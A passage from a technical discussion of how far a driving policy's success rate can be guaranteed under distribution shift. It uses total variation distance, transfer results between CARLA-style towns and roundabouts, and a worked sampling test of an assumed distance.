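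The transfer experiments can still show when a distance bound would have failed. The total variation distance between two distributions of routes is at least as large as the fall in success rate from one to the other. Filos and colleagues describe results in which learning by cheating succeeded on almost every route in Town02 but in only 8% of the roundabout runs. Apart from sampling error, the distance between these two sets of routes must therefore be at least 0.9. A certificate based on an assumed distance of 0.2 would have guaranteed a success rate of nearly 80% at the roundabouts.

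A policy's performance may fall only slightly even when the new environment is far from the training environment. The policies from InDRiVE performed no worse in Town02, but another policy might depend on some detail of Town01 that Town02 lacks. One policy's results therefore cannot establish the distance needed to certify another policy.

A simple way to check the assumed distance directly would be to fix a policy, calculate its guarantee from rural routes and that distance, and then test the policy on a random sample of city routes. Suppose the guarantee is a success rate of at least 79%. If the car completes 60 of 100 city routes, its true success rate there is at most about 68% with 95% confidence, so the assumed distance was almost certainly too small. If it completes 90, the result is compatible with the guarantee, but the distance could still be too small for a policy with different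 weaknesses.
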